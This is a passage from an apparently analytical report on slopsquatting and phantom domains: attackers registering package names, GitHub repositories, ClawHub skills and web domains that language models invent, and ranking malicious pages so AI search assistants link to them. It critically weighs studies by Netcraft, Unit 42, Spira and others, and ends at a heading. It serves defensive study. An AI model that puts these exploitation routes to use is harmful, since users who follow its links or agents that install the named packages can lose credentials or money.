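The author then replaced the data-collecting code on one server with a harmless message, and told Misal and Raj that the aim had been to prove to companies that they were vulnerable and perhaps to earn bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. Misal and Raj softened their language after that. They also noted that no secrets or credentials seemed to have left the affected computers, which contradicts Koi's claim that the campaign was actively stealing npm tokens and GitHub credentials. Misal and Raj's account looks more reliable on this point because they had compared the code line by line.

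For a developer who installed it, unused-imports was malware whatever its author intended, but it is weak evidence about criminals. Malware counts in general have this problem. According to OpenSourceMalware, bug-bounty researchers accounted for between 25 and 41 percent of the malicious packages that entered OSV's database between October 2024 and January 2025. Some of the 23 names in Churilov's data may also have been published by researchers.

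The origin of the name **react-codeshift** is much clearer. It blends two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, and Eriksen traced it to a single upload to GitHub on October 17, 2025. The upload contained 47 skill files that a language model had written, apparently without anyone reviewing them, and at least two contained instructions for agents to run the nonexistent package. Other people copied the collection, and by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 repositories. About a hundred of these were copies with the file still in its original place. One user had put the file into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

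All 237 repositories trace back to one mistake, and none was a major project. But a model had to invent the name only once for it to reach every agent that loaded the skill file.

Eriksen registered the name on January 14 as a harmless placeholder and concluded that nobody had been compromised. The package received about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. He attributes the first batch to scanners and the rest to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, though a few curious people could also account for the later downloads.

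### What download counts can prove

Much of the argument about slopsquatting rests on download counts, which are easy to misread. In his study of package names that appeared in documentation and scripts but that nobody had published, Eriksen estimates that every new version of an npm package gets 60 to 100 downloads from security scanners and mirrors (servers that keep copies of the registry). His company, Aikido, claimed 128 such names, and the packages were downloaded 121,539 times between July 2025 and January 2026.

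Scanners can't account for most of that total, because three names received 79 percent of the downloads and one of them drew nearly 4,000 in a single week. Scanners may account for the busiest day, January 16, which had 4,236 downloads. Aikido claimed 114 of the 128 names in January, and publishing that many packages would by itself produce roughly 7,000 to 11,000 automated downloads.

The three popular names are all real commands that come in packages with other names, as huggingface-cli does. Developers had been typing them because they followed instructions in documentation and scripts. Some AI assistants may have repeated those instructions, but the download counts don't show whether they did. A package can evidently get tens of thousands of downloads under a name that people got wrong without a model's help, so a high count doesn't prove that a model was responsible.

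Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that unused-imports was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, more than three months after OSV listed it as malware. She suggests that developers were following AI recommendations or outdated documentation, or had projects that already depended on the package and kept reinstalling it. Automated build systems can install the same package many times a day, so 233 downloads may represent only a few projects. The downloads may also have done no damage, because npm has put the name under a security hold and anyone who installed the package after that received npm's placeholder.

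The original PhantomRaven packages were downloaded 86,000 times, or about 680 times each. That is more downloads than a single release would get from scanners, but Koi doesn't separate real installations from automated ones or say how many followed an AI recommendation.

If a package's downloads stay well above the level of scanner traffic, machines somewhere are still requesting it by name, and whoever owns the name could run code on them. The package react-codeshift had only 12 downloads in the five days after its release, so even if it had been malicious, it would probably have had very few victims. There could still have been more victims than downloads, because a company's internal mirror can download a package once and pass it on to many computers.

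### GitHub repositories and skills

Attackers can do the same with other things that people fetch by name. In July 2026 Spira and colleagues described this problem for GitHub repositories and skills, and called it "HalluSquatting". Their abstract gives rates of up to 85 percent for repositories and up to 100 percent for skills. The 85 percent does not match the detailed results, in which models got the address of some projects wrong every time. Neither maximum is very informative without the conditions it was measured under.

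| Request | System | Wrong identifiers | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five famous projects from 2013 to 2018 | Six models without tools | 0.9% | 0–19% by project and model |
| Ten trending projects from 2025 | Six models without tools | 92.4% | 0–100% by project and model |
| The same ten recent projects | Google's Gemini CLI | 82% of usable addresses | 58–100% by project |
| 14 selected skills | OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 20–100% by skill |

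Whether a model gives the correct address for a project depends almost entirely on the project's age. Each of the older projects had more than 180,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and had existed for years before the models' training ended. Models gave correct addresses for recent projects only when those projects had appeared before the model's training ended. A newer model will give the correct addresses for the ten projects from 2025 and will presumably fail on those that became popular last month. The 92.4 percent figure therefore applies to requests for new and fashionable projects, not to repositories in general.

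Attackers can exploit only some of these mistakes. Models often attribute a project to an account that already belongs to somebody else, which an attacker can't register. In the tests on recent projects, 27 percent of the answers named an account that was still available to register, ranging from 2.8 to 58 percent by project. Models also disagreed with one another. Of the 1,616 different addresses they gave, only 18 were both available and given by at least two models. When asked about the same project repeatedly, some models gave one address more than 90 percent of the time, while others gave as many as 91 different addresses.

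The results also depended heavily on the tool and on how often the model searched the web. In Cursor CLI, four of six models gave wrong addresses for 1.5 to 8 percent of requests about the recent projects. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73 percent of its runs and made no mistakes in 155 usable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31 percent of its runs, and its answers were wrong 71.5 percent of the time on average.

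The skill tests used ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. ClawHub shows users a readable title for each skill but installs it by a separate identifier, so the assistant has to find the identifier that matches the title. Spira and colleagues tried 14 skills ten times each. In 127 of the 140 trials, the assistant chose an identifier that nobody had registered. This happened in nine or ten of the ten trials for 12 of the skills, in seven trials for another skill, and in two for the last.

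The researchers picked these skills because their titles seemed likely to cause trouble, so the rates don't measure how often installation goes wrong across the marketplace. But one of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, and OpenClaw never installed the right one in 40 attempts with four models. Two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, made similar errors. In tests of all three assistants on three skills, 85 of 90 trials ended with an unregistered identifier.

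For the tests that needed a claimed name, Spira and colleagues uploaded harmless copies of the genuine skills and of one genuine repository, then removed the copies afterward. The experiments therefore measure how assistants behave, but not whether attackers have claimed such names. They also did not test the platforms' malware scanning.

ClawHub raised this last point in its reply to the researchers. It accepted that mistaken identifiers are a supply-chain risk and was considering whether to reserve the most dangerous ones. But it argued that an attacker who claims a name must still get past its security scans. Spira and colleagues answer that other researchers have got past such scans with simple methods and have found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub.

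Most of the other companies treated the problem as outside their responsibility. GitHub replied that registering an available name is normal use of its site and that the fault lies with the models and agents. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that their bug-bounty rules don't cover model output, and Cursor excluded the report because its program doesn't cover prompt injection. Google passed the report to a product team, and Cline, which makes a coding assistant, said it would consider adding warnings. With responsibility divided this way, it is unclear who would notice if attackers began claiming these names in earnest.

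### The dispute over how much slopsquatting occurs

In April 2024, IDC (2024) noted that nobody knew of a real attack that used an invented package name. Several security companies now think that this has changed. Koi Security describes PhantomRaven as active exploitation that affects thousands of developers. On whether slopsquatting is happening now, Durnas writes "We think so", but concedes that nobody can prove what attackers intend with a name. One example of a weaponized AI invention, according to OpenSourceMalware, is a package that was still on npm, with 168,000 downloads, after somebody had reported it.

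Churilov found only one confirmed malicious registration among 2,282 invented names. Of the three famous cases, two were researchers' placeholders. In the third, the author claims to have been doing research and may not have had AI-invented names in mind. None of these sources traces a stolen credential or a damaged system to a name that a model demonstrably invented.

There are probably more real cases than confirmed ones. A developer who loses credentials to a malicious package may never find out how it got onto the computer, and an investigator who finds the package has little reason to ask whether a chatbot suggested it. Churilov also left 22 packages unopened. But this uncertainty is a better reason for a warning than for accepting Koi's claim of thousands of victims, which depends on download totals and on an interpretation of the campaign's names that now looks weaker.

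For now, slopsquatting looks like a method that works in tests but that few attackers have demonstrably used. Attackers may have better options, since an invented name reaches only the people a model gives it to, while a hijacked update to a popular package reaches everyone who installs it. Slopsquatting could become more attractive as agents install more software without asking, because a wrong name would then lead to an installation more often.

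Agents' logs could also make the dispute easier to settle. A person rarely remembers why they installed a package, but an agent's log can contain the user's request, any searches, and the command that followed. An investigator could then check whether the package name came from the model's memory or from a page it had read. Registries' logs of requests for nonexistent packages would also help, because they cover names that nobody has claimed yet.

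## Checking the web addresses that models supply from memory

Models invent web addresses as well as package names, and the danger depends on which part of the address is wrong. In an address such as https://login.bank.example/help/reset (nobody can register a domain ending in ".example"), the browser uses the hostname, login.bank.example, to find a server, then requests the page at the path, /help/reset. The registered domain is the end of the hostname, bank.example. Whoever holds it can create any subdomain, such as "login", without anyone else's approval.

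Many people read addresses from the left, which helps scammers. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of the security questions that people ask language models, includes one user's question about whether phishing sites use addresses that begin with PayPal's domain. Phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, do use such addresses. For example, paypal.com.attacker.example belongs to the holder of attacker.example, who can use "paypal.com" as a subdomain.

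A model can therefore go wrong in three places:

| Invented part | What the user usually sees | Who can put a page there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path on an existing site | A "not found" page | The site's owner |
| Subdomain of a registered domain | An error, because no server answers | The domain's holder |
| Unregistered domain | An error, because no server answers | Anyone who registers it |

A stranger can't take over an invented path or subdomain at a real bank, so it only wastes the user's time, but anyone can buy an unregistered domain, often for a few dollars.

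Shared platforms are an exception, because they let strangers claim part of an address on a domain that the platform owns. Spira and colleagues exploited this on GitHub, where the path begins with an account name. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, found a less obvious case in networks that serve files directly from npm packages, at addresses that contain the package's name. If a model invents the name and an attacker slopsquats on it, the network will deliver the attacker's file from its own trusted domain. The four models they tested produced between 24 and 200 such names each.

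A model can also supply a domain that was real when the model learned it but has since lapsed. Li and Gao found that GPT-4o-mini recommended a file on a domain that once belonged to a JavaScript library. The domain was available to buy, and the library's npm package was still being downloaded 433 times a week.

### Netcraft's login test

The best-known test of invented domains dates from 2025. Netcraft, a company that finds phishing sites and gets them taken down, asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The questions were ordinary ones, such as a user might ask after losing a bookmark. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the answers contained 131 different hostnames on 97 domains:

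| Domains | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belonged to the right brand | 64 | 66% |
| Unregistered, parked or without content | 28 | 29% |
| Belonged to an unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

The last two rows give the widely repeated figure of 34 percent, which is a share of distinct domains. Netcraft also describes it as a share of hostnames, and at one point says more than one in three users could land on a site the brand doesn't own. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs* likewise reported the models gave wrong answers more than a third of the time.

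Netcraft's test does not show how often models give a wrong address, because it counted each domain once and Netcraft did not publish the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 100 requests for a bank's login page, gives the right domain 97 times, and gives a different wrong one each of the other three times. Three of the four domains it named, or 75 percent, are wrong, but only 3 percent of its answers are. Counting each domain once makes a model look worse whenever its correct answers repeat and its mistakes vary, and one would expect that pattern in this test.

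The 28 inactive domains also include both parked and unregistered ones. A stranger can't simply register a parked domain, because it already has a holder, who may be waiting for a buyer. Netcraft says that many of the unregistered domains were easy to claim but does not give a number.

Netcraft also reports that the model did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global brands. This is plausible, since training data will contain fewer examples of a small bank's address, but Netcraft gives no figures for it. The result is a poor guide to how a current assistant looks up a login page, because OpenAI has replaced GPT-4.1 several times since the test and Netcraft doesn't mention giving the model a search tool.

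### Unit 42's larger count

On June 30, 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Phantom Squatting*, a much larger study covering 913 brands, including banks, shops, government services and gambling sites. An AI agent researched each brand's products and wrote a total of 685,339 questions about them. Two small, cheap models answered the questions, and the researchers collected 2.1 million distinct addresses from the answers. They then looked up each address in threat databases, visited the pages that existed, and compared the registration details with the real brand's.

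The threat databases listed 13,229 of the addresses, or 0.61 percent, as malicious. About two-thirds of these were malware sites and 16 percent were phishing pages. Another 41,313 addresses looked risky, for example because the domain was parked. The largest group, 809,455 addresses or 37 percent of the total, led to nonexistent domains by Unit 42's count.

Unit 42 does not name the two models, which came out in April and June 2025. The April model had the higher rate of nonexistent addresses, 44.6 percent against 27.5 percent, but if Unit 42 classified the addresses correctly, it gave attackers fewer domains to buy. Unregistered domains accounted for 20 percent of the June model's failures, or about 5.5 percent of all its addresses. Unit 42's totals imply an equivalent figure of roughly 3 percent for the April model. The two models had nearly the same rate of addresses flagged as malicious,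 0.64 and 0.56 percent.

The researchers also varied the temperature, or randomness, of the models' answers. The rate of nonexistent addresses was 34.6 percent at a temperature of 0.1, 32.5 percent at 0.7 and 43.1 percent at 1.5. High randomness evidently makes models invent more addresses, but lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.1 did not reduce the rate. Unit 42 argues that a domain that appears even at 0.1 is especially valuable to an attacker, because the model will give it to many users. This argument holds if those users ask similar questions.

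Unit 42 also values domains that both models invent, though it doesn't report how many there were. Li and Gao found an average overlap in invented domains of only 0.70 percent across their four models, all older than Unit 42's.

### Two totals that don't fit together

Unit 42's headline finding is that about 250,000 invented domains are open to registration, but other figures in the same report allow for at most about 87,630. The model made up an unregistered root domain in that many addresses, or 10.8 percent of the nonexistent ones. Each address has only one root domain, so the number of distinct domains is lower if any appears twice. Unit 42 describes the other nonexistent addresses as invented paths and subdomains on domains that exist, so they add no unregistered domains.

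Unit 42 does not reconcile the two numbers. It says only that its researchers extracted the parent domain from every failed address and put the unregistered ones on a watch list. Most likely, some addresses counted as subdomain errors also had unregistered parent domains. In one of Unit 42's own cases, the models generated a nonexistent "admin" subdomain of an unregistered domain. If the researchers counted such addresses as subdomain errors, the 250,000 figure is possible, but their description of that category and the 10.8 percent figure are both wrong. Alternatively, the 250,000 may include domains that are already registered.

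The 37 percent figure has a related problem. Unit 42 says it tested addresses through the domain name system, which turns a hostname into the location of a server and doesn't receive the path. Yet 49.7 percent of the 809,455 failures are supposed to be invented paths on registered domains. A wrong path on a working site produces a "not found" page rather than a domain lookup error, so the researchers must have used another test that they don't describe.

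Until Unit 42 explains its categories, 87,630 is the safer upper limit for the number of registrable domains, though even that figure depends on the classification. It is still an average of nearly 100 for each of the 913 brands. But treating the 37 percent as the share of addresses that an attacker could buy overestimates the problem about ninefold.

### Domains that attackers registered

Unit 42 watched new registrations for names on its list and describes six domains that attackers or unknown buyers registered:

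| Imitated organization | Time from prediction to registration | What Unit 42 found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | A kit that collected card details, identity data and one-time passwords |
| A national postal service | 51 days | A copy of the service's site offering a malicious Android app |
| A sports betting company | 45 days | A copy that collected passwords from users in Bangladesh |
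| A competing betting company | 40 days | A site on the same template, from the same person |
| A European retail bank | 35 days | A new registration of a domain that had lapsed |
| A bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months before the prediction | A page that collected companies' login details |

Unit 42 says its advance warnings ranged from 18 to 51 days, but none of the cases it describes had an 18-day warning. Its list of technical indicators includes one more domain, with no date or explanation. In the European bank case, Unit 42 reports the registration but doesn't describe an attack.

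The dates show that Unit 42 could predict some of the domain names that attackers would use, which is useful to a bank that wants to buy or watch them. They don't show that the attackers got the names from a model. Someone imitating a bank will naturally try adding "login" or "business" to its name, and so will a model asked about the bank's business portal.

Attackers were making up such names years before chatbots existed. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2017) searched almost six years of domain records for names that combine a well-known brand with other words. They found 2.7 million for 268 brands, about 10,000 per brand. Four in ten added only one word, and the added words tended to fit the brand's line of business. Not all of these domains were abusive, and a regional postal service attracts fewer than a global brand. Even so, a watch list with tens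 of thousands of entries was bound to match some registrations by coincidence.

Unit 42's study, like Churilov's study of package names, has no comparison group of names that no model produced, so its results can't distinguish coincidence from copying. It also doesn't report how many of the watched domains anyone registered, so the hit rate is unknown.

The timing of the Emirati case is evidence that the attacker did not copy the domain name from either model in the study. The attacker registered the domain on April 1, 2025, the same month one of the models came out and before the other was released. An older model could have suggested the name, but the attacker could also have come up with it using common sense. Unit 42 treats the case as historical proof of its theory, but also writes that models and human attackers "independently converged" on the same name, which would mean the attacker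 did not need a model.

Unit 42's strongest example is the postal marketplace. The models gave the domain at every temperature, and the attacker had used an AI coding assistant to build the phishing kit, named Montana Empire. Unit 42 concludes that the models and the attacker arrived at the domain through the same mechanism. But it describes logs of the attacker using the assistant to copy the real shop, write the server code and set up control through the messaging service Telegram, and doesn't describe any request for a domain.

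### Victims

None of Unit 42's cases shows a person reaching the fake site through an assistant. Phishers normally send links in emails and text messages or buy advertisements, and whoever registered these domains may have done the same. Unit 42 presents no logs of visitors arriving from a chatbot, which would help settle the question.

Summaries of the study have claimed more than the evidence supports. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database with a summary labelled "AI generated", says that the practice has led to credential theft. The kits that Unit 42 found could steal credentials, but Unit 42 did not report any thefts from people whom an assistant had misdirected.

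One documented loss came from an address that a model supplied but had not invented. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token. The code sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam service, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes. The scammers had spread documentation for the service across GitHub, Medium and other sites. Netcraft investigated what appears to be the same operation and found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into public projects, some of which showed signs of being written with AI coding tools.

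The user published the whole conversation, so it is clear how the answer led to the theft. The case also shows that human involvement can give little protection. The user went through several rounds of corrections with ChatGPT to make the script run, without noticing that the script gave away the key.

Chen and colleagues then tested how readily models reproduce scam addresses without searching. They had language models write programming requests based on the text of known scam sites, and gave the requests to four models from 2024 and 2025. On average, 4.24 percent of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. Next, they gave seven newer models 1,377 requests on which all four earlier models had failed. On the 1,035 of these that didn't themselves name a scam site, the newer models' failure rates ranged from 14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused many requests, to 49 percent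 for DeepSeek V3.1.

The researchers used the hardest requests they could find, and they warn against reading the rates as estimates for ordinary programming. But the results change how to interpret the 13,229 malicious addresses that Unit 42 labels "hallucinated" in a chart. A threat database can only list an address that somebody has already seen. Some of the 13,229 may therefore be real scam addresses that the models learned in training, and others may be guesses that happened to match an attacker's domain. Unit 42 does not separate the two or say how many domains the addresses belong to.

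A scam address that a model has memorized has a real domain, so looking up whether the domain exists won't catch it, but a blocklist can.

### Rates in ordinary use

Unit 42 wrote its questions to make models invent things, and says it exploited known weaknesses such as a model's tendency to accept false premises and go along with requests that sound official. One question asked for the test version of a postal marketplace's payment system, and another for the administrators' dashboard. A customer tracking a parcel won't ask for these, though an attacker might. Unit 42 also discarded every answer in which the model gave no address or said it didn't know, so its percentages don't measure how often a model sensibly declines to guess.

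The wording of the prompt alone can change the result a great deal. When Li and Gao gave the small model Llama-3.1-8B ordinary programming questions, 0.32 percent of the domains it named were invented or lapsed. When they also asked it to recommend a package, the rate was 4.58 percent.

Three other studies come closer to everyday use, although each counts something different:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate |
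| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and Gao | Domains in answers to programming questions that were invented or lapsed | 1.67–3.35%, by model |
| Rao and colleagues | Addresses cited in research answers that were dead and had no archived copy | 3.0–13.3%, by model |
| Law | Addresses that users opened from ChatGPT and that led to "not found" pages | 1.01% |

Li and Gao's study is the most relevant to phantom domains. When a domain didn't respond, they checked with the domain seller GoDaddy whether it was available, so their figure excludes broken paths and parked domains that nobody is selling. The models they tested, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, are now old.

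Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten models and research agents that could search the web. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had never saved it. GPT-4.1, from the family that Netcraft tested, invented 5.4 percent of its addresses by this measure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its deep research mode had the highest rate, 13.3 percent, so models can make up addresses even when they have access to search. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the archive misses many real pages, and counting those that have since gone offline as invented pushes the rates up. They also counted whole addresses, so most of the failures could be wrong paths on real sites.

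Law (2025), in *New Study*, used data from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, to examine addresses that people had opened. Of 8.3 million distinct addresses that ChatGPT users visited, 1.01 percent led to a page with "404" or "not found" in its title, compared with 0.15 percent for visitors from Google. The figure was 0.21 percent for Gemini and 0.58 percent for Claude. These higher rates suggest that assistants invent some of the addresses, such as one for a newsletter page that a company's blog might have but doesn't. However, the data came from software installed on existing websites, so the study can't detect when an assistant sends users to an unregistered domain, which is the mistake that attackers could exploit.

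The share of everyday answers containing a domain that a stranger could buy is therefore unknown. When older models named domains from memory, it was probably a few percent at most, and lower for famous brands, whose addresses appear throughout the training data. Neither Netcraft's 34 percent nor Unit 42's 37 percent is a reasonable estimate for a current assistant that searches before it answers.

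### Why reputation filters miss new domains

Companies and browsers usually protect people from malicious addresses with filters that rely on a domain's history. Blocklists contain domains that somebody has reported, threat feeds contain domains that researchers have seen in an attack, and reputation scores take time to build up. A domain that an attacker has just registered has no history for these filters to use.

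Attackers can cause harm during that gap. Unit 42 saw malicious content appear within hours of registration, and the Montana Empire attacker had put the phishing kit on a server before registering the domain. Some attackers extend the gap by showing harmless pages to automated scanners, or by making visitors solve a puzzle that scanners can't.

Unit 42 says that a phantom domain is "born clean" because it comes from the model's own vocabulary. A simpler reason is that the domain is new, an advantage shared by every newly registered phishing domain. An assistant changes how the address is delivered. Ordinary phishing needs an email, a text message or an advertisement, and a mail filter or a suspicious reader may stop it. An assistant gives the address to a user who has just asked for it, with no message for a mail filter to examine.

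Filters can also take a long time to add malicious domains. Kintis and colleagues reported that a fifth of the abusive domains in their data reached a public blocklist only about 100 days after first appearing in domain records, and that nearly 60 percent of abusive domains stayed in the records for more than 1,000 days. When Chen and colleagues reported scam domains that their models had produced but that were not on the scam lists they used, a major blocklist added 62 of them. The models' training data ended by August 2024, so these sites had probably been running for over a year.

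A filter could instead block every domain that is only days or weeks old. This would stop many new phishing sites, but it would also block some honest new businesses and miss an attacker who registers a domain and waits. Expired domains are even harder to filter, because a buyer may inherit years of good reputation. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reported in August 2026 that the security company Infoblox had counted about 65,000 re-registrations of expired domains a day in the first half of the year. If a model associates one of those domains with the trusted service that used to be there, both the model's memory and the filter's records will make the new owner's site look trustworthy.

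## Malicious pages that assistants find through search

An assistant that searches the web has less need to guess an address, because it can copy one from a page it has found, but that page may belong to an attacker. According to Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, a test of four assistants in June 2026 found a link to a live malicious site in 1.7 percent of answers to everyday questions about banks and shops. A malicious page can get into an answer simply by turning up in a search and looking like what the user asked for, without any hidden instructions.

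### From a question to a link

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, examined ten AI search products and found that they work in broadly the same way. Five were commercial, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The others were open-source programs, which the researchers ran themselves so that they could read the internal logs. Suppose a user asks where to buy a certain brand of boots in Norway:

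1. The model decides whether to search. If it treats the question as one it can answer from memory, it answers straight away.
2. It rewrites the question as one or more search queries, such as the brand's name followed by "official store Norway". Eight of the ten products clearly do this.
3. The assistant sends the queries to a search engine, or to an index that its maker runs, and gets back a list of pages with their addresses, titles and short extracts, and often their text.
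4. It scores the pages for relevance and keeps the best ones.
5. The model reads those pages, writes an answer and adds links.

A fake Norwegian boot shop can get through all of this. The attacker's main task is search-result manipulation, which means publishing or promoting the page in ways that raise its ranking so that the search engine returns it. Marketers call the permitted version search engine optimization, or generative engine optimization when they aim at assistants. The relevance score may then help the attacker, because it doesn't measure who owns the shop and the page is about the right brand and country. If the real company doesn't sell in Norway and has never published a page about it, the model may have only the fake shop's description of itself.

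An ordinary search engine would show the same fake shop in a list of results, along with its domain. An assistant may reduce that list to a sentence naming one shop, which leaves the user with less to compare.

### Login pages

Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach online accounts at several of the world's largest banks and retail brands, in words that a customer might use. The assistants gave 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links, or about seven links each. Netcraft reports two percentages, from which the approximate numbers follow:

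| What Netcraft counted | Share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with a malicious link | 1.7% of answers | 49 |
| Malicious links | 0.28% of links | 58 |

The 1.7 percent is therefore a share of answers, about one in 59. Most of the affected answers must have contained a single malicious link among several links. The position of that link matters. In one case, the first link in Copilot's answer led to a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo. In another, a user who asked for the official website of the American retailer Kohl's would have got a link to a fake shop.

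Netcraft says Perplexity returned the most malicious results, but gives no rates for individual assistants. It also doesn't say how many brands it tested or how often an answer came with a warning. If a few phishing sites account for most of the 58 links, the rate could change sharply when those sites go offline.

The 1.7 percent shouldn't be compared with the 34 percent from Netcraft's 2025 test, because the older figure was a share of distinct domains. Netcraft argues that the problem has moved from invented addresses to real malicious ones. That is plausible for assistants that search, but Netcraft doesn't say how many unregistered or parked domains appeared in 2026, so its figures can't show that one problem has replaced the other.

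Netcraft also thinks that attackers are writing pages specifically to attract assistants, and considers it "almost certain" that they will rely on this more than on registering invented names. Its evidence is thin. The fake Kohl's shop and the Wells Fargo page look like ordinary phishing, and nothing in Netcraft's account shows that their makers had assistants in mind. Its best example is a stunt from February 2026, in which a journalist published a page on his own website claiming that he was the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Several major search products repeated the claim. One page can be enough to supply an answer when nobody else has written about the subject, but someone imitating Wells Fargo has to compete with the bank's own site and thousands of pages that link to it.

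Netcraft sells protection against brand impersonation, so it has a commercial reason to predict more of it.

### Shops

Questions about where to buy something produced a higher rate. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, put the same questions about 151 brands to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The brands included Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. The Verge covered the study in November, and a Russian news report, Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, describes the method. Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds:

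| Assistant | Answers containing a risky site |
| --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |
| All three | about 9% |

Podqi's "risky" covers more than Netcraft's "malicious". It includes shops that pretended to be a known brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains, which are harmless until a scammer takes them over. Neither Antipov nor Landymore (2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*) says how many sites fell into each category, so it isn't clear how many could have stolen a card number.

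Podqi also counted sites that the assistant only mentioned or warned against. Of the answers with a risky site, 57 percent recommended it as a place to shop, 34 percent included it without comment, and 9 percent advised against it. Assistants therefore recommended a risky site in about 5 percent of all answers, which is a better estimate of bad advice than the 9 percent in the table.

When ChatGPT's answers contained a risky site, they warned the user 24 percent of the time, more often than those of Gemini or Perplexity. If Podqi collected the same number of answers from each assistant, as the published totals suggest, Gemini and Perplexity together warned in about 3 percent of their answers that contained a risky site. Gemini still looks safest overall because it named risky sites half as often as ChatGPT.

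The rate was 16 percent for questions about international shipping and regional websites. Some brands have no regional site, and the assistants sometimes made one up or offered someone else's site. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links appeared about twice as often for small brands as for well-known ones. An attacker imitating a small brand has fewer genuine pages to compete with.

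The overall rate fell from 12 to 7 percent between the two September rounds. Antipov doesn't explain the fall. The assistants may have improved, or some of the sites may have disappeared. A change that large within a month suggests that the 9 percent rate isn't a lasting property of these products.

Google and OpenAI replied that they continue to improve the accuracy of answers and their protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its strong results in independent tests and conceded that no service is perfectly accurate. Podqi's chief executive, Trevor West, told The Verge that shoppers should always verify a chatbot's source before entering personal or card information. That advice is sound, though Podqi sells protection to brands. The study used questions prepared in advance, so it doesn't show how many real shoppers followed such a link or lost money.

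### Brands without a website

When a brand closes its website, people searching for it have no genuine site to find. The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley entered administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026, and the retailer Next absorbed it. In June, TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, had found links to imitation Russell & Bromley shops in ChatGPT's shopping results. The sites offered discounts of up to 80 percent, took orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details.

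Anna Jones of Ask Silver explained that customers were still searching for the brand although it no longer had an official website. This fits Podqi's results for regional shops, where a genuine page is often missing too. But the lack of an official site can't be the whole explanation, because Ask Silver also found links to a clone of Dunelm, a home furnishings retailer that is still trading and tells customers to use only its official site and app.

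Jones also suggested that scammers may have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT with misleading data, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* repeats this suspicion. Search is a simpler explanation, because an assistant can find a new clone shop and link to it without anyone having altered what the model learned in training. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to ask the same model with search switched off, and the reports mention no such test. They also give no rate, so Ask Silver's findings show that the problem happens but not how common it is.

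### Evidence from real attacks

In May 2026 Microsoft described a campaign aimed at people with powerful graphics cards. The attackers imitated the download pages of popular utilities, including HWMonitor, which displays a computer's temperatures and other hardware readings. Visitors received the real program along with a malicious file. The attackers then gained remote access to the computer and used its graphics card to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft identified more than 150 domains linked to the campaign since March.

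There is firm evidence that manipulated search results led users who were looking for the software to the fake pages. Microsoft offers three pieces of evidence that chatbots may also have led users there. In April it saw reports that users "may have been directed" to the domains by assistants. Some traffic possibly came from chatbot interactions, according to records on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and links. Microsoft also shows an answer in which an assistant linked to domains that later proved malicious, but calls this example "illustrative" and says it doesn't indicate a systemic problem with any AI service.

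That answer is good evidence that an assistant gave out the links at least once. The traffic records are weaker evidence, because a security researcher who clicked a link to investigate it might leave the same trace as a victim. Microsoft doesn't connect any infected computer to an assistant's answer or say which assistant was involved. Its report opens less carefully, stating as fact that the malicious sites come up in chatbot interactions. Microsoft sells security software and runs Copilot, so it has commercial reasons both to overstate the threat and to understate it.

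The campaign suggests that attackers may not need to target assistants separately. If an assistant draws on search results they have already manipulated, their pages can reach its users without extra work.

*Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026), from the security company ESET New Zealand, reports on 30 days of data about the addresses and other content in ChatGPT's answers. Researchers found fake shops, cryptocurrency scams, imitation login pages and malicious code. The data appears to come from actual use, which would make it more realistic than answers to prepared questions. ESET says that ChatGPT "routinely" directs users to high-risk sites, but doesn't say how many answers it examined or how many were unsafe.

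ESET's categories are broad as well. They include links to "potentially unwanted applications", which may be a nuisance rather than an attack, and malicious scripts that ChatGPT itself wrote, which are unrelated to search. Like Netcraft and Podqi, ESET sells protection against the threat it describes.

### Assistants and ordinary search

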